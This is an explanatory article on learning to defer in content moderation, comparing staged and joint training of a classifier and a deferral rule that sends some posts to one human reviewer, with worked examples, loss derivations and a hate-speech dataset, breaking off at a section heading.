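# Training a content classifier and its deferral rule together when one human reviewer takes the rest

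## How a classifier and one human reviewer share moderation decisions

Content moderation means deciding which posts on an online platform break its rules. Large platforms receive more posts than people can read, so software decides on most of them and human moderators review the rest. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote that at Facebook and elsewhere an algorithm filters out content that is easy to recognise as inappropriate, and a team of moderators screens what remains. Machine-learning researchers call the training of such a system "learning to defer". The model learns to label some posts itself and pass the others to a person, so that the two together make as few mistakes as possible. The theory began with the simplest case, in which the model defers to one person.

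The text of each post goes first to the *rejector*, a function that returns 0 or 1 before anyone has labelled the post. If it returns 0, the *classifier*, a model that sorts harmful posts from acceptable ones, labels the post and the platform acts on that label. If it returns 1, the post goes to the *reviewer*, a human moderator, and the platform acts on the reviewer's decision. The platform doesn't average the classifier's and reviewer's decisions or check one against the other.

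In *AI, Meet Human*, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) contrast this division of labour with human oversight, where a moderator sees the machine's label and then accepts or overrules it. They report that people in that role tend either to distrust the machine too much or to accept its output uncritically. Under deferral, the reviewer judges the post independently. Training can change the classifier and the rejector but not how the reviewer judges, and the only information available about the reviewer is a record of past decisions.

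Three labels can attach to the same post. The *reference label*, y, is the one that counts as correct. The classifier's output, h(x), is the label the model returns for the text x. The reviewer's decision, m, is the label this particular moderator would give. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* that the reference label in hate-speech data is often a majority vote among several annotators, while deferral depends on the judgement of one specific person. That person can disagree with the majority, so m can differ from y even though both come from people.

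An "error" here therefore means only a disagreement with the reference label. Punzi and colleagues note that moderation policies are vague and change often, and having annotators vote on labels does not fix that. A reviewer who opens the thread, recognises a threat and marks the post harmful is still counted as wrong if the annotators saw only the text and voted it acceptable.

A training post that has x, y and m is called a *reviewer-labelled post*. Many training posts have only x and y, because one reviewer cannot review a whole dataset.

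### The system loss

The quantity to make small is the *system loss*, the expected error of the classifier and reviewer as a team. Mozannar and Sontag write it as

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here h is the classifier and r the rejector, with r(x) = 0 when the classifier keeps the post and r(x) = 1 when the reviewer gets it. The symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. E is the average over posts, their reference labels and the reviewer's decisions m, which are included because the same moderator may judge similar posts differently. For each post, only the term for whichever of the two decides can be non-zero, so a mistake the other would have made does not count.

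Five invented posts show the counting.

| Post | Reference label y | Classifier h(x) | Reviewer m | Rejector r(x) | Error counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An open threat | harmful | harmful | harmful | 0 | 0 |
| 2. A question about bus times | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | 0 | 0 |
| 3. "Bring matches", in a thread about burning down the town hall | harmful | acceptable | harmful | 1 | 0 |
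| 4. A user quoting abuse she received | acceptable | harmful | acceptable | 0 | 1 |
| 5. A coded insult the reviewer has never met | harmful | harmful | acceptable | 1 | 1 |

The loss on this sample is 2/5, or 0.4. The classifier alone would also have a loss of 0.4, with errors on posts 3 and 4. The reviewer alone would have a loss of 0.2, with an error only on post 5. The team therefore does no better than its weaker member, entirely because of how the posts were routed. Sending post 4 to the reviewer and leaving post 5 with the classifier would reduce the loss to zero with the same classifier and reviewer.

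*Coverage*, the share of posts the classifier decides itself, is 3/5 under both routings, so it gives no hint of which is better. (The literature is not quite uniform on the word: Punzi and colleagues define coverage this way but also use it for a limit on how many cases may go to the human.)

The formula gives every mistake the same weight. A platform may well consider leaving a threat online worse than removing a joke, and Mozannar and Sontag's general version allows for that by replacing the two error indicators with arbitrary loss functions.

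### The best possible rule

If the true probabilities were known and h and r could be any functions, we could find the best pair by considering each text x separately.

If the classifier keeps the post and outputs label k, it errs with probability 1 − P(y = k | x). The smallest such error comes from the likeliest label. Write p(x) for that label's probability; the classifier's lowest achievable error on x is 1 − p(x). If the reviewer takes the post, the error is 1 − q(x), where q(x) = P(m = y | x) is the reviewer's probability of being right on posts with this text. The system loss is an average over texts, and the rejector can choose separately for each one, so the minimum comes from taking the smaller error every time:

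defer when p(x) ≤ q(x), and otherwise output the likeliest label.

The resulting loss is the smaller of 1 − p(x) and 1 − q(x), averaged over all x. It is never higher than the loss of the better party working alone. Mozannar and Sontag proved the rule in this form, and it remains the standard starting point. For example, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, start from the same loss with several experts and compare the top label probability with the best expert's chance of being right. They leave ties with the classifier, while Mozannar and Sontag send them to the human, but the loss is the same either way.

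The rule so far does not account for the reviewer's time. Mozannar and Sontag note that it is easy to add a cost c(x) for consulting the human, so that the rule defers a post when p(x) ≤ q(x) − c(x). With the classifier at 0.90, the reviewer at 0.93 and a cost of 0.05, the classifier decides the post, because 0.90 is greater than 0.88.

In this solution, the best classifier is the best ordinary classifier, and only the rejector depends on the reviewer. This holds because the derivation allowed every possible function, whereas actual training methods choose from a limited set.

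### What the reviewer can see and the model cannot

Even when the classifier has learned from a huge number of posts, q(x) can be much higher than p(x), partly because the reviewer can see information that the classifier can't. Suppose 70 per cent of posts reading "See you at the town hall tonight. Bring matches." concern a candlelit vigil and the rest are threats. The classifier receives only the text, so it must give all of them the same label and will be right at most 70 per cent of the time. More training data would help it estimate that percentage more accurately but would not raise it. A reviewer who can open the thread sees which kind of gathering it is and may be right 95 per cent of the time.

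A human reviewer may have relevant information that the model lacks. Punzi and colleagues give an example from moderation, a message that refers to an event outside the platform. Charusaie and colleagues give one from medicine, in which the model has the chest X-ray and the radiologist also has the patient's records. Privacy rules can also cause this problem by keeping information from the model that the human is free to use.

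The rejector has no access to the context either, so it cannot identify which of the "bring matches" posts is the threat, or whether opening the thread will settle a given case. It can learn from past decisions that the reviewer is usually right about texts like this one. The quantity q(x) is only the reviewer's accuracy averaged over the contexts in which the text appears. The reviewer's advantage depends on the working arrangement as much as on the person, so q(x) falls if the review screen shows only the text.

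### The older reject option

Engineers let classifiers decline to answer long before anyone modelled the reviewer. C. K. Chow of IBM analysed this option for character-recognition machines, whose rejected patterns were rescanned or inspected by hand. Chow's 1970 paper, reprinted in Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), gave the optimal rule, which is to reject a pattern when its highest label probability falls below 1 − t. Here t is the penalty for a rejection, on a scale where a correct answer has a penalty of 0 and an error has a penalty of 1. Chow also pointed out that avoiding one error usually takes more than one rejection, because the machine would have labelled some of the rejected patterns correctly. The number of rejections needed to avoid each further error rises as the error rate falls.

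This is the system loss with the reviewer's error replaced by a constant. Put c in place of 1{m ≠ y} and the loss becomes

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + c · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Under the same post-by-post comparison, the classifier now hands over a post when 1 − p(x) ≥ c, that is, when p(x) ≤ 1 − c. With c = 0.1, it keeps only the posts on which its confidence is above 90 per cent. For two labels, c must lie strictly between 0 and 1/2. At c = 0, handing over every post gives the lowest expected loss. At 1/2 or above, handing over has no advantage, because a coin toss is wrong only half the time.

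*Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) kept the constant penalty for rejection but learned the classifier and a separate rejection function together. Earlier methods mostly trained a classifier and then rejected whatever fell below a confidence cut-off. Cortes and colleagues learned the two together because a cut-off can be too rigid when the classifier comes from a limited family. In their one-dimensional example, the best available classifier switches label at a point θ, while the region worth rejecting is everything to the left of another point. A confidence cut-off can only reject a band centred on θ, so no setting of it produces the right region.

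*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits this line of work with establishing joint training of a predictor and a deferral function, so joint training was in use before the formula included a human.

### From a fixed price to the reviewer's own errors

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) found that most of the literature assumes a constant penalty for deferring. This is convenient, but it describes an odd reviewer, one who errs at the same rate on every post. *Predict Responsibly*, by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017, usually cited by its 2018 publication), replaced the fixed penalty with the human decision-maker's own loss on each case. It also gave the problem its present name, learning to defer, and proved that the reject option is a special case: if the decision-maker has a constant loss α, adjusting the penalty for deferring by α makes the two objectives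 identical.

The trainable version of the classifier produces two outputs for each case, a predicted label probability and a probability π of passing the case to the human reviewer. During training, a random draw selects which loss counts on each example, using the human's loss with probability π and the model's loss otherwise. A smoothed form of the draw lets gradient descent adjust both outputs. At test time, the model passes the case on whenever π exceeds 0.5.

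Madras and colleagues tested this with simulated decision-makers who were inconsistent, were biased or had extra information, and reported gains in accuracy, fairness or both. Simulated decision-makers are an easier test than real ones. Mozannar and Sontag later proved that minimizing a multiclass version of this loss can fail to find the best rule, even when the model can represent any function. Later work has kept the new objective but moved away from this particular method.

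The benefit of the change is clearest with two posts that are equally hard for the classifier, with p(x) = 0.70 for both. The first is the "bring matches" post, which the reviewer gets right with probability 0.95. The second is a jibe in a slang that the reviewer barely knows, which the reviewer gets right with probability 0.55.

A confidence cut-off must treat these posts the same way, because the classifier is equally confident about both. Keeping both gives 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 expected errors, and deferring both gives 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50. The optimal rule defers the first and keeps the second, which gives 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35 and takes half as much of the reviewer's time as deferring both.

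Madras and colleagues give the example of a melanoma detector that is poor at spotting non-pigmented melanomas. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Punzi and colleagues warn that, with the reject option in general, the rejected cases may be just as hard for the human. Conversely, a classifier that is 92 per cent sure should still hand over a post that the reviewer would get right 99 per cent of the time, provided the gain in accuracy is worth the reviewer's time.

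Confidence is still useful if the reviewer is about equally reliable on every kind of post, because q(x) is then nearly constant and the optimal rule becomes a confidence cut-off again. The survey's warning that Chow's rule assumes exact probabilities still applies, since a trained model supplies only estimates. The case for deferral over rejection depends on the reviewer being better at some posts than at others.

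### Two ways to train the pair

Since p(x) and q(x) are unknown, both functions have to be learned from data, and there are two established ways to order this work. Charusaie and colleagues define them formally, writing H for the set of classifiers and R for the set of rejectors available to the training method.

*Staged training* first picks the classifier in H that makes the fewest errors over all posts. It then holds that classifier fixed and picks the rejector in R that gives the lowest system loss.

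*Joint training* picks the classifier from H and the rejector from R together, choosing the pair with the lowest system loss. The classifier's errors count only on the posts that the rejector leaves to it, so the best classifier depends on the rejector, and vice versa.

Staged training first solves ĥ = argmin P(h(x) ≠ y) over H and then r̂ = argmin L(ĥ, r) over R, while joint training solves (h*, r*) = argmin L(h, r) over H and R together. Recent papers, including *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, call joint training "single-stage" and staged training "two-stage".

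The second step of staged training often fits another model to predict when the reviewer will be wrong, then gives each post to the classifier or the reviewer, whichever has the lower estimated error. Joint training needs a smooth substitute for the system loss, which is too hard to minimise directly. The most common design for joint training is a single network with one extra output for deferral. When the set of candidate classifiers H is too limited to contain the best possible classifier, staged and joint training can produce different classifiers.

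## A worked example in which joint training makes fewer errors

This example uses an invented queue of 100 posts, 60 from gaming threads and 40 from general threads. Half the posts in each group are harmful. In gaming threads, a post is harmful exactly when it contains a certain threat pattern, such as a street address next to a time. Slurs appear in half of the harmful gaming posts and half of the acceptable ones, so they don't help identify harm there. In general threads, a post is harmful exactly when it contains a slur, and the threat pattern appears in half of the harmful posts and half of the acceptable ones.

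The classifier may use only one cue, and it labels a post harmful when that cue is present. The rejector uses only the type of thread. These limits leave two possible classifiers and four possible rejectors. The reviewer plays a lot of games and errs on 3 of the 60 gaming posts, but on 12 of the 40 general ones. The table gives the team's errors for every pair of classifier and rejector.

| Rejector | Classifier uses threat cue | Classifier uses slur cue |
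|---|---|---|
| Keeps every post | 20 | 30 |
| Defers general posts | 0 + 12 = 12 | 30 + 12 = 42 |
| Defers gaming posts | 20 + 3 = 23 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Defers every post | 15 | 15 |

Staged training first picks the classifier that is more accurate alone, so it compares the entries in the top row and chooses the threat cue, which makes 20 errors against 30. It can then choose only from the threat column, where the lowest entry is 12, with the general posts going to the reviewer. Joint training searches the whole table and finds the entry with 3 errors. The system loss is 0.12 with staged training and 0.03 with joint training, compared with 0.15 for the reviewer alone.

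The joint solution uses the classifier that is worse on its own. All 30 of its errors fall on gaming posts, which the reviewer gets right 57 times out of 60, so none of them count once the rejector defers those posts. The threat cue is accurate on gaming posts, where the reviewer needs little help. On general posts it does no better than chance and the reviewer is wrong 30 per cent of the time, and a rejector trained afterwards can only choose between them.

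### Charging for reviews

Joint training sends 60 posts to the reviewer and staged training sends 40, so some of the improvement comes from extra human work. Suppose each error adds 1 to the loss and each review adds c. The staged team's loss is then 12 + 40c if it defers the general posts and 20 if it defers nothing, so it stops deferring at c = 0.2. The joint team's loss is 3 + 60c.

| Cost per review, c | Staged total | Joint total | Gap |
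|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 17/60 (about 0.28) | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Above 17/60, joint training also chooses the threat cue and keeps every post, and the two methods agree.

A cap on reviews works in much the same way. Say the reviewer has time for only 40 posts, and the platform draws them at random from the gaming threads. With the slur cue, the classifier would make 10 errors on average on the 20 gaming posts it keeps, and the reviewer would make 2 on the other 40. The total of 12 matches the staged result, so in this queue joint training makes fewer errors only if the reviewer can take more than 40 posts.

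### Giving the classifier more to work with

If the classifier can instead use both cues and the thread type, it can apply the threat cue in gaming threads and the slur cue in general ones, and it makes no errors. Staged training finds this classifier in its first step, and the rejector then sends nothing to the reviewer, so joint training can't reduce errors any further.

More inputs help only if they let the model class include the right function, which here requires the thread type. A classifier with both cues but no thread type has to follow one cue when they disagree, as they do on 30 gaming posts and 20 general ones. Its best policy is to follow the threat cue, which again gives 20 errors and brings back the earlier gap of 12 against 3.

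### Two groups and a straight boundary

Mozannar and Sontag give a geometric version of the same problem. Each case is a point in space, and the classifier must separate the labels with a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in more). The cases form two groups, and a flat boundary works well in the smaller one. The larger group has two clusters. In one, only a complicated curve can separate the labels. In the other, nothing in the model's input can separate them, but the reviewer has extra information that does. The reviewer labels every case in the larger group correctly.

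A classifier trained first is fitted to minimise average error over both groups, so it will probably end up with a boundary that suits neither. Joint training can fit the classifier to the smaller group and use a second flat boundary, the rejector, to send the larger group to the reviewer. This pair performs as well as any pair of functions could, however complicated.

Mozannar and Sontag tested a simpler version with simulated data. In each of 200 trials, they drew two random groups of points in ten dimensions, with 1,000 points for training and 1,000 for testing. The simulated reviewer applied the best possible rule for one of the groups. The staged method used one linear model to predict the label and another to predict the reviewer's accuracy. Joint training's team accuracy was on average 6.39 percentage points higher than the staged method's (95 per cent interval 3.71 to 9.06), and roughly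 matched that of a benchmark given the group of each training point.

However, the gain appeared with only one of the three settings tested for the joint loss, the one that doesn't reward the classifier for fitting points the reviewer already gets right. With the other two, joint training only matched the staged method, because the loss still rewarded fitting every label and the linear model was too simple to do that and adapt to the reviewer as well. So a joint loss does not guarantee the benefit, even in an example designed to show it.

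A classifier with too little capacity can also create extra work for the reviewer. *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) redraws an example by Gagan Bansal and colleagues with 35 points and a reviewer who is always right. The most accurate straight-line classifier gets 24 points right alone, but the team has to defer 20 points to get 34 right. A line chosen with deferral in mind gets only 21 right alone, but the team reaches the same 34 with 15 deferrals. Li and colleagues then fit a curved boundary without considering deferral, and the conflict between the classifier's own accuracy and the reviewer's workload disappears.

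### How large the gap can be

Charusaie and colleagues bound the worst-case gap using the *VC dimension*, a standard measure of how flexible a model class is. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n texts as harmful or acceptable. The class "shatters" the texts if, for every labelling, it contains a function that produces that labelling. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Straight lines in a plane have d = 3, since they can produce all eight labellings of three points in a triangle but never all sixteen labellings of four points.

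In the queue, the one-cue classifiers have d(H) = 1. There are only two of them, and shattering two posts would take four. The rejectors have d(R) = 2, because they can keep or defer a gaming post and a general post in all four combinations.

The quantity that Charusaie and colleagues study is

Δ = min over H, R of max over queues and reviewers of [ L(ĥ, r̂) − L(h*, r*) ]

where (ĥ, r̂) is the staged pair, (h*, r*) is the joint pair and L is the system loss. The maximum picks the queue and reviewer that are worst for staged training. The minimum picks the most favourable model classes among those with the given VC dimensions. For two labels, with enough data to solve both training problems exactly, their theorem gives

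1/(d(H) + 1) ≤ Δ ≤ d(R)/d(H)

With d(H) = 1,000 and d(R) = 10, the worst-case gap is between about 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

The lower bound comes from an extreme version of the queue that contains only two texts, both harmful: a gaming post with the threat pattern and no slur, and a general post with a slur and no threat pattern. Neither cue catches both. Suppose the gaming text is very slightly more common, and the reviewer always gets the gaming text right and the general text wrong. Staged training picks the threat cue, so both the classifier and the reviewer get the general text wrong, and the team makes errors on almost half the queue. Joint training picks the slur cue, defers the gaming text and makes no errors. The gap between the two error rates approaches 1/2, which is 1/(d(H) + 1).

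Extending the example to a more flexible class of classifiers takes d(H) + 1 texts, of which the classifier can label all but one correctly. The classifier from staged training mislabels the rarest text, which in this example is also the one the reviewer gets wrong. The rejector needs a VC dimension of at least 2 so that it can defer one text and keep another.

For the upper bound, Charusaie and colleagues use classifiers that can flag at most d(H) texts as harmful and rejectors that can defer at most d(R) texts. Joint training doesn't have to flag the texts it defers, so it can use up to d(R) flags on other texts. Staged training has already used its flags where they prevent the most errors, so the spare flags can prevent no more errors than the d(R) least useful of its d(H) flags. Those account for at most a share d(R)/d(H) of the errors that all d(H) flags prevent.

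The lower bound applies to every model class, so for any classifier of finite capacity there is some queue on which staged training makes more errors than joint training. The upper bound applies only to well-chosen classes, so a large class that lacks the right function can still leave a wide gap between the two methods. The classifier with both cues but no thread type was a small example of this.

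Charusaie and colleagues also checked whether the gap shrinks on ordinary data. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, and simulated a reviewer who was perfect on five classes and guessed at random on the rest. They trained classifiers of eight sizes, from one channel per convolutional layer to a hundred, and kept the rejector's size fixed. Over ten repeats, the accuracy advantage of joint training fell as the classifier grew. They chose a simple architecture because stronger ones can get close to 100 per cent on these images, which would have left little gap to study. The experiment supports the direction of the theorem, though with a simulated reviewer whose accuracy depended only on the image's class.

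### When training the classifier alone loses nothing

Charusaie and colleagues prove that the gap is zero if the model class contains the best possible classifier, the one that gives every post its most likely label. That classifier has the lowest error on each post, so it also has the lowest error on any set of posts that a rejector might leave to it. Knowing the rejector in advance would therefore not change the choice of classifier, even if the rejector comes from a limited class. This result assumes unlimited data. With finite data, the comparison also depends on how many reviewer-labelled posts there are.

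Li and colleagues call a condition of this kind "weak realizability". It is weak because it requires the best classifier to belong to the class but allows it to make errors. Their main results are for regression, in which the model predicts a number such as the strength of a concrete mix, and assume a fixed penalty for handing a case over. An appendix extends the condition to two-label classification, again with a fixed penalty. The proof by Charusaie and colleagues is more relevant to moderation, where the reviewer's accuracy varies from post to post.

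Li and colleagues also prove a bound for regression models that don't meet the condition. The staged pair's excess loss is at most the sum of two terms: the predictor's average squared distance from the best predictor, and the average error in estimating the predictor's loss on each case. A nearly ideal predictor therefore adds little to the team's excess loss, even if it was trained without regard to the rejector. The argument relies on squared error and does not carry over directly to harmful-or-acceptable labels.

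They also prove that joint training can get stuck at a predictor and rejector that changing either one alone cannot improve, even though a better pair exists. Their proof is for regression, but the staged solution to the 100-post queue has the same problem. The threat cue is the best classifier when the general posts are deferred, and deferring the general posts is the best rejector when the classifier uses the threat cue. A method that starts there and adjusts one part at a time will therefore stay at 12 errors instead of reaching 3.

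Experiments on small public datasets gave mixed results. With a target of handing over 30 per cent of cases, the better staged method had a squared error of about 33 on concrete strength, against 45 for the better joint method. On aircraft-wing noise, the joint method had the lower error, at 4.9 against 6.1.

### Large language models as the classifier

A large language model can use both cues, as well as the surrounding thread if the platform supplies it. Li and colleagues remark that neural networks can meet their condition, and modern language models are far larger than the networks they tested. The argument that limited capacity justifies joint training is therefore much weaker than for linear models.

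An experiment by Montreuil and colleagues supports the same conclusion, though with 8 to 32 experts instead of one reviewer. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, they trained a classifier and a separate deferral network either together or in stages, and average team accuracy differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Joint training helped only when the classifier and deferral rule shared one network, which added 0.3 to 0.5 points over separate networks. They suggest that the experts' decisions can improve the features the shared network learns, which would be a benefit of joint training unrelated to a shortage of capacity.

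A language model with enough capacity to represent the best classifier for a platform's rules might still misread gaming banter as threats if it hasn't been trained on enough of that platform's posts. Joint training could then help by improving the model most on the posts the reviewer handles badly, but in practice the model is often fixed. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) focuses on learning the deferral rule alone, on the grounds that retraining modern pretrained models can be prohibitively expensive.

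Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built a moderation system in stages like these. A language model labels each item, and a small separate model estimates the chance that the label is right, using signals such as the probabilities of the possible answers and the language model's stated confidence. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the item goes to a person. The paper reports a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than existing uncertainty measures gave.

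Their formula gives each review a fixed penalty, on the assumption that the review catches the error. This is the reject option described earlier, which doesn't account for where the reviewer is weak. They set the penalty for a review at about 0.64 of the penalty for a mistake. At that ratio, neither staged nor joint training would defer any post in the invented queue.

The language model in this system can also label the evidence inconclusive, for example because a transcript is missing. Those items go to senior reviewers, since a larger model would still lack the transcript. Charusaie and colleagues make the general point, in discussing their theorem, that a very rich classifier may not need training that accounts for the reviewer, but the team may still need to defer to reach the lowest error.

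Only the reviewer can open the thread containing the "bring matches" message, and staged and joint training both give the same label and the same decision to defer. The reviewer's extra information is a reason to have a good rejector, but not to train the classifier differently. If the platform can show the model the thread too, the classifier may become accurate enough that the message no longer needs a reviewer.

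## One network with an extra output for deferral, tested on hate speech

The dominant design for joint training comes from Mozannar and Sontag, who treated "send this to the reviewer" as one more label. An ordinary network that sorts posts into K labels outputs one score per label. Theirs has K + 1 outputs: for a text x, it computes the label scores g₁(x), …, g_K(x) and a deferral score, g⊥(x). The post goes to the reviewer if the deferral score is at least as high as every label score. Otherwise, the platform acts on the label with the highest score. The label scores serve as the classifier, and their comparison with the deferral score is the rejector.

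An engineer who already has a text classifier only needs to add one output and change the loss function, which adds almost no computation. On the CIFAR-10 images, Mozannar and Sontag also tried computing the deferral score with a separate network and got identical results.

### Why the system loss needs a substitute

The system loss counts errors, so gradient descent cannot minimize it directly. Suppose the network scores a post 2.0 for harmful, 1.5 for acceptable and 1.0 for deferral, and the reference label is acceptable. The network keeps the post and labels it harmful, so the loss is 1. Raising the score for acceptable to 1.6 brings the network closer to the correct label, but the loss stays at 1 until that score passes 2.0, when the loss drops to 0. Everywhere else the slope is zero, so the training procedure cannot use it to determine which way to adjust the scores.

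Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) note in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that minimising the count is NP-hard even in simple settings, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large instance in reasonable time. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the count.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, give a short derivation of the surrogate. Write a for the network's output, which is either a label or "defer". With one reviewer, the system loss on a single post equals

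1{a ≠ y} + 1{m = y} · 1{a ≠ defer} − 1{m = y}

If the network defers to a reviewer who is right, this gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If it outputs a wrong label on a post the reviewer would have got right, it gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The final −1{m = y} doesn't depend on the network, so training can ignore it. The other two terms are ordinary classification errors. The first is not outputting the reference label, and the second is not outputting "defer" on posts the reviewer gets right. The standard smooth replacement for a classification error is the *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the wanted answer. Replacing both errors with it produces the loss that Mozannar and Sontag had already derived in a different way.

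### The cross-entropy surrogate

The network first turns its scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, using the *softmax* function:

p_i = exp(g_i) / [exp(g₁) + … + exp(g_K) + exp(g⊥)]

The surrogate loss on one post is then

L = −log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p⊥

The label term, −log p_y, applies to every post and shrinks as the network puts more weight on the reference label. The deferral term, −log p⊥, applies only to posts where the reviewer agreed with the reference label, and it shrinks as the network puts more weight on deferring. If the reviewer was wrong, only the label term remains. Reducing it still discourages deferral, because the outputs sum to 1 and a higher p_y leaves less for p⊥. Which wrong label the reviewer chose doesn't affect the loss.

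A harmful post might get outputs of 0.5 for harmful, 0.1 for acceptable and 0.4 for deferral. If the reviewer got it wrong, the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If the reviewer got it right, the loss is 0.69 − ln 0.4, or 1.61. This second loss falls as either p_y or p⊥ rises, but they cannot both be close to 1, and the loss is lowest, at 1.39, when each is 0.5. So if the network already gives the right label an output of 0.9 and the reviewer is also right, training will lower that output.

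The surrogate is convex in the scores, so for a given post the scores cannot get stuck in a false minimum. If the logarithms are to base 2, the surrogate is also never smaller than the system loss. Whenever the team errs, some other output is at least as large as p_y, so p_y is at most 1/2 and the label term is at least 1.

### Why minimising it gives the right rule

Mozannar and Sontag proved that the surrogate is *consistent*: the functions that minimise it, out of all possible functions, also minimise the system loss. The proof considers one text x at a time. Write q for the reviewer's chance of being right on that text. Averaged over the possible reference labels and reviewer decisions, the loss is

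−[P(y = 1 | x) · log p₁ + … + P(y = K | x) · log p_K] − q · log p⊥

The label probabilities add up to 1, so the weights in front of the logarithms add up to 1 + q. The derivative of this expression with respect to any score g_i is (1 + q) · p_i − w_i, where w_i is the weight on output i. Setting it to zero gives the best outputs:

p_k = P(y = k | x) / (1 + q) for each label k, and p⊥ = q / (1 + q)

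Dividing all the quantities by 1 + q doesn't change their order, so the deferral output is highest exactly when q is at least as large as the highest label probability. This is the optimal rule for deferring.

Suppose a post has a 0.7 chance of being harmful and a 0.3 chance of being acceptable, and the reviewer is right with probability 0.8. The network's outputs are 0.7/1.8 = 0.389 for harmful, 0.3/1.8 = 0.167 for acceptable and 0.8/1.8 = 0.444 for deferral. The network defers, which lowers the chance of an error from 0.3 to 0.2. If the reviewer is right with probability 0.6 instead, the outputs are 0.438, 0.188 and 0.375, and the network classifies the post as harmful itself.

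The earlier loss by Madras and colleagues leads to the wrong decision in that second case. In the multiclass version that Mozannar and Sontag analysed, the best rejector defers when the entropy of the label probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, exceeds the reviewer's chance of error. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 have an entropy of 0.61, and the reviewer's chance of error is 0.4, so the rejector defers a post that the classifier is more likely than the reviewer to get right.

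Consistency is a guarantee for unlimited data and unrestricted functions. It does not ensure that training will find an error-free classifier and deferral rule within a limited model class, a property known as realizable consistency. Mao and colleagues give a more concrete guarantee. If the model class can reach the lowest possible surrogate loss, and training gets within ε of it, the system loss is within 2√2 · √ε of its own minimum. For example, an ε of 0.0001 guarantees a system loss within about 0.03 of the best, or three extra errors per hundred posts. For more limited classes, the bound has extra correction terms and is weaker.

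### The weight alpha

Mozannar and Sontag added a weight, α, to the label term on posts the reviewer gets right:

L_α = −(α · 1{m = y} + 1{m ≠ y}) · log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p⊥

At α = 1 this is the original surrogate. A smaller α shifts the classifier's training toward posts the reviewer gets wrong, and at α = 0 it learns from those posts alone. In the simulated two-group test, joint training with α = 0 beat staged training by 6.39 points.

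The loss is no longer consistent if α is not 1. In the earlier example, the post has label probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the reviewer is right with probability 0.6 whichever label is correct. With α = 0.5, the weight on "harmful" falls from 0.7 to 0.7 × (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.49, while the weight on deferral stays at 0.6. The network therefore defers, and the chance of an error rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

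In practice, the inconsistent setting sometimes does better. On CIFAR-10, Mozannar and Sontag simulated reviewers who were perfect on some of the ten classes and guessed on the rest. Team accuracy was higher with α = 0.5 than with α = 1 for every reviewer who had not mastered all ten. The gap was widest for the reviewer who knew nine classes, at 99.0 per cent against 97.7. Eager deferral does little harm when the reviewer never errs on a familiar class, but the same does not hold for a moderator who is right 60 or 80 per cent of the time on a kind of post.

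Because the best α depends on the reviewer, Mozannar and Sontag recommend tuning it. As a shortcut, they train the network once with α = 1 on about 80 per cent of the training data. They then fine-tune a copy on the remaining data for each candidate α between 0 and 10, and keep the copy with the best team accuracy on separate validation data. In the same step, they choose a threshold τ, so that the network defers only when g⊥ exceeds the highest label score by at least τ. Raising τ keeps more posts with the classifier, so a platform can also adjust it to reach a chosen coverage.

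### The Davidson tweets

Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on moderation with a public collection of tweets from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017). Davidson and colleagues started with the website Hatebase's list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. They searched Twitter for those terms, found 33,458 users and collected all their available tweets, 85.4 million of them. They then drew a random sample of 25,000 from the collected tweets that contained a term on the list.

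Paid crowd workers then sorted each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. Their instructions were to consider context and not to treat an offensive word as proof of hate. At least three people labelled each tweet, and the majority vote became the reference label. The released data has 24,783 tweets. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate speech detectors, reports that 1,430 are hateful (5.8 per cent), 19,190 are offensive (77.4 per cent) and 4,163 are neither (16.8 per cent).

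With these proportions, a program could reach 77.4 per cent accuracy by calling every tweet offensive, and up to 94.2 per cent without ever recognising hate speech. The sample is also very different from a platform's ordinary traffic because the tweets were found by keyword search, and most ordinary posts contain none of the keywords.

The labels are imperfect too. Davidson and colleagues found tweets that the workers had probably mislabelled, including a complaint about a sports team's racist name marked as hate speech. They also noticed that workers tended to label racist and homophobic terms as hateful but sexist ones as only offensive. The workers unanimously labelled only 1.3 per cent of tweets as hate speech.

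In 2017, Davidson and colleagues built a logistic regression classifier using word counts, parts of speech and similar features. Its overall precision was 0.91 and its recall 0.90, but for hate speech alone, precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61.

### Joint and staged training on the tweets

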